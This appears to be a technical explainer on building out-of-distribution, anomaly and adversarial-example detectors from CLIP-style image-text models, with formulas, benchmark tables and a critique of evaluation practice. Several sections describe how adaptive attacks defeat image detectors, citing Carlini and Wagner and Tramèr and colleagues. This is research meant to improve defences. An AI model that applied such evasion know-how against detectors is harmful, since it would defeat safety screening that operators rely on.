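# CLIP-style vision-language models for detecting anomalies and attacks

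## How CLIP compares images with text, and how a detector is built on it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the text describes the image well. Since the text can be anything, a user can test a picture against "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cracked bottle" without first collecting labelled pictures of either. Other groups have since trained similar models. Here, a "CLIP-style model" is any image encoder and text encoder trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

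Researchers also use these models to detect images that a system should not trust. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image matches none of the classes that the user has listed. An anomalous image shows a familiar object with a defect, such as a scratch on a bottle. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model err, and a poisoned image is one planted in a training set to corrupt any model trained on it. Researchers also use them to find images produced by generative models and ordinary photographs of things that a platform does not allow.

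### Two encoders and one training objective

Radford and colleagues (2021) describe the original model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs. The image encoder maps a picture to a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder maps a caption to an embedding of the same length (512 numbers in the widely used ViT-B/16 version, where "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "B" for the base size, and 16 for the side in pixels of the patches into which the encoder cuts the image). The measure of how well an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

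$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction.

Training works on batches. A batch of $N$ pairs yields $N^2$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss that training minimises is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

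The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$ among all images in the batch. Both rise as the true pair becomes more similar relative to the mismatched pairs.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, the first is only about 1.1 times as probable as the second at a temperature of 1. The ratio is about 4 at 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, and about 22,000 at 0.01. They made the temperature a learned parameter and clipped it to keep it from falling below 0.01.

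Adding the same constant to all the similarities in a batch leaves this loss unchanged, so training determines how similarities compare with one another but not what any single value means. This matters for every detector built on the model, because a cosine similarity of 0.25 can be judged high or low only by comparing it with the values that ordinary images get.

Classification needs no further training. The user writes each class name into a short template such as "a photo of a dog", computes the text embeddings once, and assigns each image to the class whose text is most similar. Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot classification and reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training images. Later papers also apply the term to methods trained on some related labelled data, so it helps to check what data each method was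 trained on.

The procedure always returns a class from the list. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tree picture that a CLIP-like model labels as a bird because nothing on the list fits better. A detector must also be able to report that an input belongs to none of the listed classes.

### The models in use in 2026

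Most successors to CLIP have kept the two encoders and changed the data, the loss or the architecture, according to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026). OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scaled training to billions of image-text pairs. SigLIP's loss classifies every image-text combination in the batch separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP's loss scores each caption relative to the others.

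The main successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), was trained with that loss plus captioning and image-only objectives, on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. In the paper's ImageNet comparison of B/16 models at the same resolution, CLIP scores 68.3%, OpenCLIP 70.2%, MetaCLIP 72.4%, EVA-CLIP 74.7%, the first SigLIP and DFN 76.2%, and SigLIP 2 78.2%. DFN's score is inflated because its training data was filtered with a network fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%.

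Image encoders from these models also process pictures for chatbots. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks pairings of an image encoder and a language model on this task. The top six pairings all use SigLIP 2 encoders, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks 25th with one language model and 36th with another. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends SigLIP 2 to video and audio.

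Detection research has moved more slowly. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to mid-2024 in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* and found that OOD researchers rarely used anything but the original CLIP. Much of the evidence on CLIP-based detectors therefore concerns the 2021 model. A threshold tuned on that model cannot be assumed to work on SigLIP 2, which was trained with a different loss to produce its similarities.

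### From a similarity to an alarm

A detector consists of a score $A(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The score should be higher for abnormal images than for normal ones, and the detector flags image $x$ whenever $A(x)>\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ catches more abnormal images but also raises more false alarms. Ming and colleagues follow a common convention and set $\lambda$ so that 95% of normal images pass.

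The simplest way to get a score from CLIP is to compare the image with texts. The texts may be the names of the expected classes, as in Ming and colleagues' maximum concept matching, where an image that matches none of the names well is suspect. They may also describe both the normal and the abnormal condition, and the score then compares the image's similarity to each description. Neither version needs training images, but someone has to put the relevant classes or conditions into words.

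When text descriptions don't separate normal from abnormal images well, a developer can use labelled examples instead. The developer leaves the encoder unchanged, computes embeddings for a set of normal and abnormal images, and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier is usually linear, with score $w\cdot u+b$, where $u$ is the image embedding and $w$ and $b$ are learned. With 512-number embeddings, it has 513 learned values, few enough to train on a modest dataset. Radford and colleagues had already tested CLIP's frozen features this way on ordinary classification. If all the abnormal training images come from one source, the classifier may learn features specific to that source and miss abnormal images from elsewhere.

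A developer who is protecting another classifier can also compare its output with CLIP's. If a road-sign classifier outputs "speed limit" and CLIP, given the same list of classes, ranks "stop sign" first, something may be wrong with the image. This comparison is useful because an attack computed on the road-sign classifier won't necessarily fool CLIP as well. But the two models also disagree when only one of them misclassifies a normal image. If one is right on 90% of normal images and the other on 76%, they must disagree on at least 14% of them, and a detector that flags every disagreement would raise a false alarm on each. A usable score therefore has to measure how strongly the models disagree.

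### Measuring a detector

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal images caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. AUROC is more usefully read as the probability that a random abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one, as explained in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a detector performs at the single threshold chosen for use.

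FPR95 fixes that choice by setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measuring the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang et al., 2017) sets out this definition. The name is easy to misread because OOD researchers count "in-distribution" as the positive class, so a false positive is an abnormal image that the detector accepts, whereas in security work it is usually a false alarm. AUROC and FPR95 can also give very different impressions of the same detector. With 100 ImageNet classes as the normal set, Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.5% and an average FPR95 of 32.6%, which means the detector ranks most pairs of normal and OOD images correctly but still accepts about a third of the OOD images at the FPR95 threshold.

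Papers on attacks report the attack success rate (ASR), usually the share of attacked inputs that achieve the attacker's aim. The aim may be to make the model output any wrong label, or a specific label chosen in advance, which is harder. Some papers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. When a detector screens the model's inputs, an attack should count as successful only if the model errs and the detector does not flag the input.

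None of these figures takes account of how rare attacks are. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal images, and that one image in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 images there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. There are also 99,900 normal images, of which it flags 4,995. That makes 5,090 alarms, and 95 of them are right: about 1.9%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of attacks, a detection rate $T$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

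$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Cutting false alarms to 1% of normal images raises the share of alarms that are correct to only 8.7%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 1,050 normal images.

On a test set with equal numbers of normal and attacked images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes such balanced sets as the usual practice in OOD research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows how far this can mislead, using an artificial detection task with one attack per hundred inputs. The ROC curve looks excellent, but precision is too low for many uses. The paper also warns against choosing the threshold on the test data, because nobody could have picked that setting in advance.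 Each of the 30 papers it examined from leading security conferences had at least three of the ten pitfalls it lists. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the list, including base rates.

### What the attacker may do and know

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it entirely, so researchers set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel's colour values. An altered image $x'$ is within the budget if it differs from the original $x$ by $\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) calls it the most commonly adopted setting for robustness tests. Real attackers don't have to stay within a budget and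 can crop, paste or redraw. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the budget by arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A model that withstands changes within the budget may still fail under realistic ones.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can calculate which pixel changes do the most damage. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one model and tries it on another, hoping both share the same weakness. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to try to defeat it as well as the model. These terms overlap. An attack can be white-box with respect to a classifier yet ignore the detector in front of it, and a paper that reports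 surviving "white-box attacks" may have tested only attacks of this kind.

It is realistic to assume that attackers have extensive access to a CLIP-based detector. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of their encoders, so any attacker can download most of the detector. At best, the defender can keep the list of texts, the small classifier and the threshold private. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not rely on secrecy of design anyway, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The published weights matter more because small perturbations can shift CLIP's own embeddings too.

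### Why a detector needs an adaptive test

The case for adaptive testing, which uses attacks designed to evade the detector, rests on failures of detectors that predate CLIP. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, all proposed over the previous year. One method used the classifier's inner layers as input and detected 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that also ignored the detector, the best version they could train detected 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. When they designed the attack to fool the classifier and detector together, the detector failed completely, and the altered images were still indistinguishable from the originals. Tailored attacks also defeated the other nine methods.

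For another of the ten detectors, keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of it on separate halves of the data, attacked the first, and tested the resulting inputs on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Two of their cases show why the quality of the test matters as much as its label. One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in that dataset, and it disappeared on colour photographs. Another detector added randomness to the network and flagged images whose classification then varied. It still detected 60% of the images in the first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to it, and would have looked sound if they had stopped there. Their revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, though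 it needed visibly larger changes to the digits and larger but still imperceptible changes to the photographs.

Many later evaluations did stop there. Researchers quickly took up the advice to test defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share tested this way rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such testing.

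These experiments show what counts as evidence that a detector is secure, although they used small networks and do not prove that a detector built on CLIP must fail. Testing a detector against attacks that ignore it measures how well it works against people who do not know it is there. An attacker who does know will try a different attack. Carlini and colleagues call passing such a test "necessary but not sufficient". The result still has some use, since many attackers make little effort, but it does not establish security. Designers also have an obvious reason not to look hard for attacks that break their own work, so outside evaluations deserve more weight than theirs.

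How much of this applies depends on whether anyone gains from evading the detector. Scratches on a product are accidental, so a factory can judge a defect detector on ordinary test images. But someone who uploads a forbidden picture may try again with a modified copy.

| Kind of abnormal input | What makes it abnormal | Is anyone trying to evade the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution image | It belongs to none of the classes on the user's list | Usually not |
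| Anomaly | A known kind of object departs from its normal state | No, apart from deliberate tampering |
| Adversarial example | Someone altered it so that a model errs | Yes, if the attacker knows or suspects that a detector exists |
| AI-generated image | A generative model produced it | Sometimes: anyone passing it off as a photograph has a reason to |
| Unsafe image | It shows content that the operator forbids | Often: some uploaders want it to get through |
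| Poisoned training sample | Someone planted it to change what a model learns | Yes: it has to survive data cleaning to have any effect |

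## Out-of-distribution images: inputs that match none of the named classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection lets a CLIP classifier reject images of things that are not on the user's list of classes. Miyai and colleagues counted 13 papers on this use of CLIP and similar models at leading venues up to June 2024, compared with six on using them to find defects in objects.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for CLIP

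Before CLIP, researchers usually called an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it came from a different distribution than the model's training images. This works for a network trained only on photographs of ten animal species, for which a photograph of a teapot is clearly OOD. But CLIP's 400 million training pairs probably include many teapots, wolves and garbage trucks, so almost no ordinary photograph would be OOD. Another older definition counts an image as OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it. Miyai and colleagues argue that this also fails for CLIP, because the classes a particular user cares about don't depend on what CLIP can recognise.

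In the CLIP literature, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. A photograph of a wolf is in-distribution for a user who lists "wolf" and "bear" but OOD for a user who lists "car" and "bus", even though both use the same model. An OOD detector also has to assign each image it accepts to one of the listed classes.

OOD detection differs from anomaly detection. An OOD detector with "bottle" on its list should accept a scratched bottle, because it is still a bottle, while a defect detector should flag it. Miyai and colleagues describe OOD detection as concerning a shift in meaning and defect detection as concerning a shift in appearance.

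If the list contains "dog" and the image shows a wolf, the image is OOD even if the two animals look alike, unless the user meant "dog" to include wolves. The name alone doesn't settle this. A drawing of a dog is in-distribution because the definition depends on what an image shows, not its style. A photograph of a dog next to a bicycle is also in-distribution, even if "bicycle" is not on the list, because the image belongs to at least one listed class. Rejecting every image that contains an unlisted object is a different task and requires a different detector.

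### Maximum concept matching

Maximum concept matching (MCM), the method that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only the class names and an unmodified CLIP model. For $K$ class names, the detector writes each name into the text "this is a photo of a ..." and computes the cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ between image $x$ and text $i$. It then applies the softmax function, which turns the $K$ similarities into positive numbers that sum to 1, and takes the largest:

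$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here a high score means the image looks normal, so the detector flags an image when its score falls below the threshold $\lambda$. Ming and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 in most experiments, far above its value of 0.01 at the end of CLIP's training.

A simpler detector would use the largest similarity directly. To see why the softmax helps, take a list of three classes and two images. An in-distribution image has similarities of 0.26, 0.17 and 0.17 to the three names, and an OOD image has 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest similarity ranks them wrongly, since 0.27 is above 0.26. The softmax scores at temperature 1 are

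$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{-0.09}}\approx 0.354 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+2e^{-0.02}}\approx 0.338,$$

which rank the in-distribution image as more normal, as they should.

The OOD image loses because it matches all three names about equally well. At temperature 1 the differences between similarities are so small that the exponentials are almost straight lines, and the score is very close to

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\bigl(1+s_{\max}-\bar s\bigr),$$

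where $s_{\max}$ is the largest similarity and $\bar s$ the average over all $K$ names. MCM at this temperature thus measures how far the best match stands above the average match. In the example that gap is 0.06 for the in-distribution image and 0.013 for the OOD image. The approximation also accounts for a finding that might otherwise seem odd. Ming and colleagues report similar performance for temperatures anywhere from 0.5 to 100, and over most of that range a change of temperature rescales the gap without changing which image has the larger one.

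How much the softmax helps depends on the task. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the list, the largest similarity alone gives an average FPR95 (the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of in-distribution images pass) of 69.1%, and the softmax lowers it to 42.7%. With 20 ImageNet classes, the softmax lowers the average FPR95 from 13.9% to 2.6%. On a list of pet breeds, where both scores work well, the softmax raises it slightly, from 0.1% to 1.7%.

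### What the theorem guarantees

Ming and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption, the softmax cannot increase the share of OOD images that pass. Let $s_2$ be an image's second-highest similarity and $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ the threshold for the detector without softmax. The assumption is that there is a constant $\delta$ such that, for every OOD image, $s_2$ exceeds the average similarity to all classes except the top one by less than $\delta$. In other words, once the best match is set aside, the image matches the remaining names about equally. The theorem then states that MCM accepts no more OOD images than the raw maximum does whenever the temperature is above

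$$T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)(\lambda_{\text{raw}}+\delta-s_2)}{K\lambda-1}.$$

The proof takes three steps. An image passes MCM only if the sum of $e^{(s_i-s_{\max})/\tau}$ over all classes is at most $1/\lambda$. Because $e^z\ge 1+z$ for every $z$, this requires the gaps $s_{\max}-s_i$ to add up to at least $(K-1/\lambda)\tau$. The assumption limits the same sum to less than $(K-1)(s_{\max}-s_2+\delta)$, so any OOD image that passes must satisfy

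$$s_{\max}>s_2-\delta+\frac{(K-1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1}.$$

When $\tau$ is above $T$, the right-hand side is above $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, so every OOD image that passes MCM would also have passed the raw-maximum test.

Ming and colleagues checked the condition on 100 ImageNet classes, with plant photographs from the iNaturalist dataset as OOD images. They estimated $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ at 0.26, $\delta$ at 0.03, $s_2$ at 0.23 and $\lambda$ at 0.011, which gives $T\approx 0.65$, below their temperature of 1. This estimate of $T$ is sensitive to small changes in $\lambda$ because $K\lambda$ is close to 1. At $\lambda=0.0106$, which also rounds to 0.011, $T$ would be 1.05 and the condition would fail. The experiment is better evidence than this estimate, because it showed that the softmax reduced FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points on the same data.

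Read literally, the assumption always holds, since cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1 and a large enough $\delta$ must exist. But $T$ grows with $\delta$, so the guarantee stops applying when $\delta$ has to be large. This happens when an OOD image resembles several listed classes but not the rest. Suppose the list has two dog breeds and three vehicles, and a photograph of a wolf has similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 to the breeds and 0.12 to each vehicle. Its second-highest similarity is 0.09 above the average of the four lowest, three times the $\delta$ that Ming and colleagues estimated. If a photograph of a listed dog has similarities of 0.26, 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, the raw maximum correctly ranks the dog as more normal, but the maximum softmax score ranks the wolf as more normal, at 0.216 to the dog's 0.209.

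Raising the temperature does not restore the guarantee, because the threshold $\lambda$ that lets 95% of normal images pass falls towards $1/K$ as the temperature rises, and $T$ then rises roughly in proportion to the temperature. The theorem also only compares two scores, so the inequality could hold even if both accepted most OOD images.

### How the class list affects performance

A longer and broader list of class names makes OOD images harder to reject. The table shows Ming and colleagues' results for MCM with CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over four sets of OOD images: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces).

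| Class list | Number of classes | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars (car models) | 196 | 0.08% | 99.89% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.33% | 99.78% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 1.86% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 2.60% | 99.32% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 7.09% | 98.66% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 32.58% | 94.48% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 42.74% | 90.77% |

Across the ImageNet lists, FPR95 rises from 0.33% with 10 classes to 32.58% with 100. Ming and colleagues attribute the rise to in-distribution images, whose best match stands out less when there are many classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the error is much lower with 200 bird species than with 100 assorted ImageNet classes, and lower still with 196 car models. The names on a car list all describe the same kind of thing, and a photograph of a meadow is far from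 all of them. The ImageNet names cover animals, tools, vehicles and buildings, so an arbitrary photograph is more likely to be close to one of them.

The four OOD sets are also fairly easy, since most of their images look nothing like the listed objects. For a harder test, Ming and colleagues chose ImageNet-20 classes that are close in meaning to those of ImageNet-10. For example, one list includes a Swiss mountain dog and the other a timber wolf. MCM accepts 5.0% of the ImageNet-20 images when ImageNet-10 is the class list, and 12.9% of the ImageNet-10 images when ImageNet-20 is the class list. So CLIP can usually tell similar classes apart when the list is short, although the error is much higher than with unrelated images.

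Ming and colleagues also tested whether a familiar background could lead a detector to accept an unfamiliar object. The named classes were land birds and water birds, and the OOD images showed other objects against the same kinds of background, such as a boat on water. MCM, which had no task-specific training, accepted 5.9% of these images. A classifier that they fine-tuned on the bird photographs accepted 39.6%, probably because it had learned to associate water with water birds.

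### Giving the detector words for the unknown

MCM has names only for what the user expects. With names for other things as well, the detector could match a photograph of a wolf to "wolf" and see that "wolf" is not on the list. Given $K$ listed names and $L$ additional ones, a natural score is the share of the softmax that falls on the listed names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=K+1}^{K+L}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

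The difficulty is finding the additional names, since nobody knows in advance what will turn up.

ZOC, published in 2022, generates candidate names separately for each image. A text decoder trained on top of CLIP's image encoder describes the picture, and the words it produces become the candidates. The decoder was trained on COCO, a set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and has trouble with other kinds of images. It may also produce a synonym for a listed class, which lowers the score of a normal image. Ming and colleagues built a stronger version with a captioning model trained on more data and a filter for overlapping words, but MCM still did better on all four OOD sets with ImageNet-20 as the class list. MCM is their own method, but an independent comparison also favors it over ZOC. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language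 Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95 of 85.2% for ZOC on ImageNet-1k, about twice that of MCM.

CLIPN uses negated class names to detect images that match none of the classes. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so ordinary CLIP training gives the word "no" little connection to images. CLIPN adds a second text encoder and a learnable "no" prompt, and trains them to represent the absence of a class. The detector can then compare how well an image fits a class name with how well it fits the negated version. CLIPN's average FPR95 is 31.1% in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. They list it among the methods that require training, while Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, list it as zero-shot.

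NegLabel takes its additional names from WordNet, a large database of English words. It ranks the nouns and adjectives by how similar their CLIP text embeddings are to those of the listed classes, and keeps the 15% that are least similar. It uses these "negative labels" in the score above, with a temperature of 0.01. The detector splits them at random into groups, computes the score once per group and averages the results. None of this requires images. On ImageNet-1k, Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 25.4% for NegLabel against 43.9% for MCM.

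Negative labels also help when the in-distribution images are drawings. Peng and colleagues replaced the normal ImageNet photographs with sketches of ImageNet classes and left the OOD images unchanged. For 95% of the sketches to pass, MCM needs a threshold so low that 70.1% of OOD images also pass. With NegLabel, 27.4% of OOD images pass, nearly the same as in its test on photographs. A sketch of a dog may match "dog" only weakly, but it still matches "dog" better than thousands of unrelated words. These results use a threshold set on the sketches themselves. A user who sets it on photographs and later receives drawings would probably reject many that belong to a listed class.

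NegLabel's performance depends heavily on its dictionary. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, its average FPR95 rose to 48.1%, worse than MCM's. Nearly all of the loss came from two of the four OOD sets. The result hardly changed on the scenes in Places, but FPR95 rose from 1.9% to 65.4% on the plants in iNaturalist, probably because WordNet contains many plant names and the list of common words does not. NegLabel's nearly perfect result on iNaturalist may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar objects for which the dictionary has no word.

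### When a negative label matches a normal image

A dictionary of negative labels also causes false alarms, which Ansari and colleagues trace to three sources. First, some negative labels are subcategories of a listed class, such as "African daisy" when "daisy" is listed. CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so a photograph of a daisy scores 0.342 for "African daisy" and 0.319 for "daisy". Second, some negative labels are proper nouns. A photograph of a beach matches "Costa Rica" (0.315) better than "beach" (0.275), although it was not taken there. Third, some images show both a listed and an unlisted object.

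Their example of the last kind is a bee on a flower, with "bee" on the list. The best-matching listed names are "bee" at 0.302 and "yellow garden spider" at 0.291. The best-matching negatives are two flowers, "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319 and "corn marigold" at 0.312. With only these four names in the formula and a temperature of 0.01, the score would be about 0.14, with the other 86% of the softmax on the flowers. The detector wrongly rejects the image.

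Ansari and colleagues address the first two problems by asking a language model, for each negative label, whether it is a proper noun or a subcategory of a listed class, and removing it if so. For images with several objects they test a combined text. The similarity for "bee and tickseed sunflower" is 0.344, above the 0.319 for the flower alone, which suggests that there really is a bee in the picture. If the listed object were absent, adding its name should not improve the match. Their method, NegRefine, computes

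$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(x,\,y_i\text{ and }\tilde y_j)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,y_i\text{ and }\tilde y_j)/\tau}+e^{s(x,\,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

over the five best listed names $y_i$ and the five best negatives $\tilde y_j$, and adds twice this value to the NegLabel score. For the bee it comes to about 0.92. This makes the detector follow the definition of OOD more closely, at the cost of 25 more text comparisons per image.

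Peng and colleagues instead correct for unsuitable negatives statistically. They treat the dictionary as a mixture of words related and unrelated to the listed classes. To get the contribution of the unrelated words, they subtract the contribution of the related words from that of the whole dictionary, with suitable weights. They estimate the related part by adding a little random noise to the text embeddings of the listed classes. The share of related words in the dictionary is unknown, so they set it to one half. The method lowers NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4%, again without any images.

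### Learning from a few labelled images

Few-shot methods use a small number of labelled images per class. Most rely on prompt tuning, which replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. The images show only listed classes, so these methods need a substitute for examples of unlisted ones. LoCoOp uses backgrounds. CLIP's image encoder produces embeddings for regions of an image, and LoCoOp trains the class prompts to be dissimilar to regions that do not show the class. LAPT starts from negative labels like those of NegLabel and tunes prompts for both the class names and the negative labels. NegPrompt also learns negative prompts.

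| Method | What represents the unknown | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Words generated for each image | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| MCM | Nothing | 43.9% | 90.8% |
| CLIPN | A learned "no" | 31.1% | 93.1% |
| LoCoOp | Backgrounds in training images | 28.7% | 93.5% |
| NegLabel | Dictionary words | 25.4% | 94.2% |
| LAPT | Tuned prompts that start from dictionary words | 23.4% | 94.7% |
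| NegPrompt | Learned negative prompts | 23.0% | 94.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary words, with a statistical correction | 22.4% | 94.5% |

Peng and colleagues report all these figures for the ImageNet-1k class list and the same four OOD sets. Labelled images seem to add little here. NegPrompt has the highest AUROC, but only by a fraction of a point, and the corrected dictionary method has the lowest FPR95 without using any images. Adding some representation of unknown classes makes a larger difference, except in ZOC, where the generated words were poor.

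### The best recent results and a problem with the benchmark

The lowest error among these recent methods belongs to one that keeps learning while it is in use. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, report an average FPR95 of 6.7% on ImageNet-1k, compared with 14.0% for InterNeg, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. TINS begins with a fixed set of negative labels, like NegLabel, but selects them by their distance from averaged embeddings of labelled training images. When a test image gets a low score, TINS treats it as probably OOD and invents a word for it. It places a learnable vector after "a photo of" and adjusts the vector to minimise

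$$1-\cos(t,v)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bigl(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the embedding of the resulting text, $v$ that of the image, $\mu_c$ the average embedding of class $c$, and $\alpha$ a weight. The first part pulls the new text towards the image, and the second pushes it away from the listed classes. If the result is far enough from those classes, it joins the negatives that TINS uses for later images. TINS therefore needs labelled images and a stream of test images that includes OOD examples, neither of which MCM or NegLabel requires.

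Such low figures may not mean much on this benchmark. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier manual check of common OOD sets, which found that 59.5% of the sampled Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images show one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They extended the check to SUN and found 26.2%. Only iNaturalist, at 2.5%, was nearly clean. Averaged over the four sets, about 28% of the supposed OOD images are in-distribution by the field's own definition, and a correct detector ought to accept most of them.

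If the samples are representative, a detector that accepts only 6.7% of all the images must therefore be rejecting at least three-quarters of those that show a listed object. Many of these are presumably scenes in which a listed object appears among other things, like the bee on the flower. The benchmark counts these wrong rejections as correct. At these levels, a lower FPR95 may partly reflect an ability to tell datasets apart by their style, which a detector that learns from the test images is well placed to acquire.

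Results are less favourable on cleaner test sets. Ansari and colleagues use four OOD sets with little or no overlap with ImageNet, including NINCO, whose images earlier researchers checked by hand. All the methods in the table below use the ViT-B/16 model.

| Method | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on NINCO | Average FPR95 over four cleaner sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 79.3% | 52.6% |
| CLIPN | 19.1% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
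| NegLabel | 1.9% | 68.7% | 35.1% |
| CSP (an extension of NegLabel) | 1.5% | 68.7% | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 62.0% | 30.1% |

NegRefine does best on average, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it still accepts 62% of NINCO images. The ranking also depends on the OOD images. CLIPN is far behind NegLabel on iNaturalist but slightly ahead on NINCO. With a long and varied class list, a detector of this kind will probably catch images plainly unrelated to the listed classes but miss many that are close to one.

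### Can an attacker make an OOD image pass?

None of the tests described so far used images altered to deceive the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that CLIP-based methods including MCM, CLIPN and NegLabel mainly address OOD detection, not adversarial detection. Few attacks on these methods have been published, and the clearest results date from 2022 and 2023.

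An attack on an OOD detector tries to make it accept an image of something outside the named classes or reject an image of something within them. An attack on a classifier need not do either. If someone perturbs a photograph of a dog slightly so that a classifier outputs "cat", the image still shows a dog, and a correct OOD detector should accept it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) makes this argument and supports it with a test in which most of the detectors, all older than CLIP, accepted such images. An OOD detector therefore can't replace a detector of adversarial examples.

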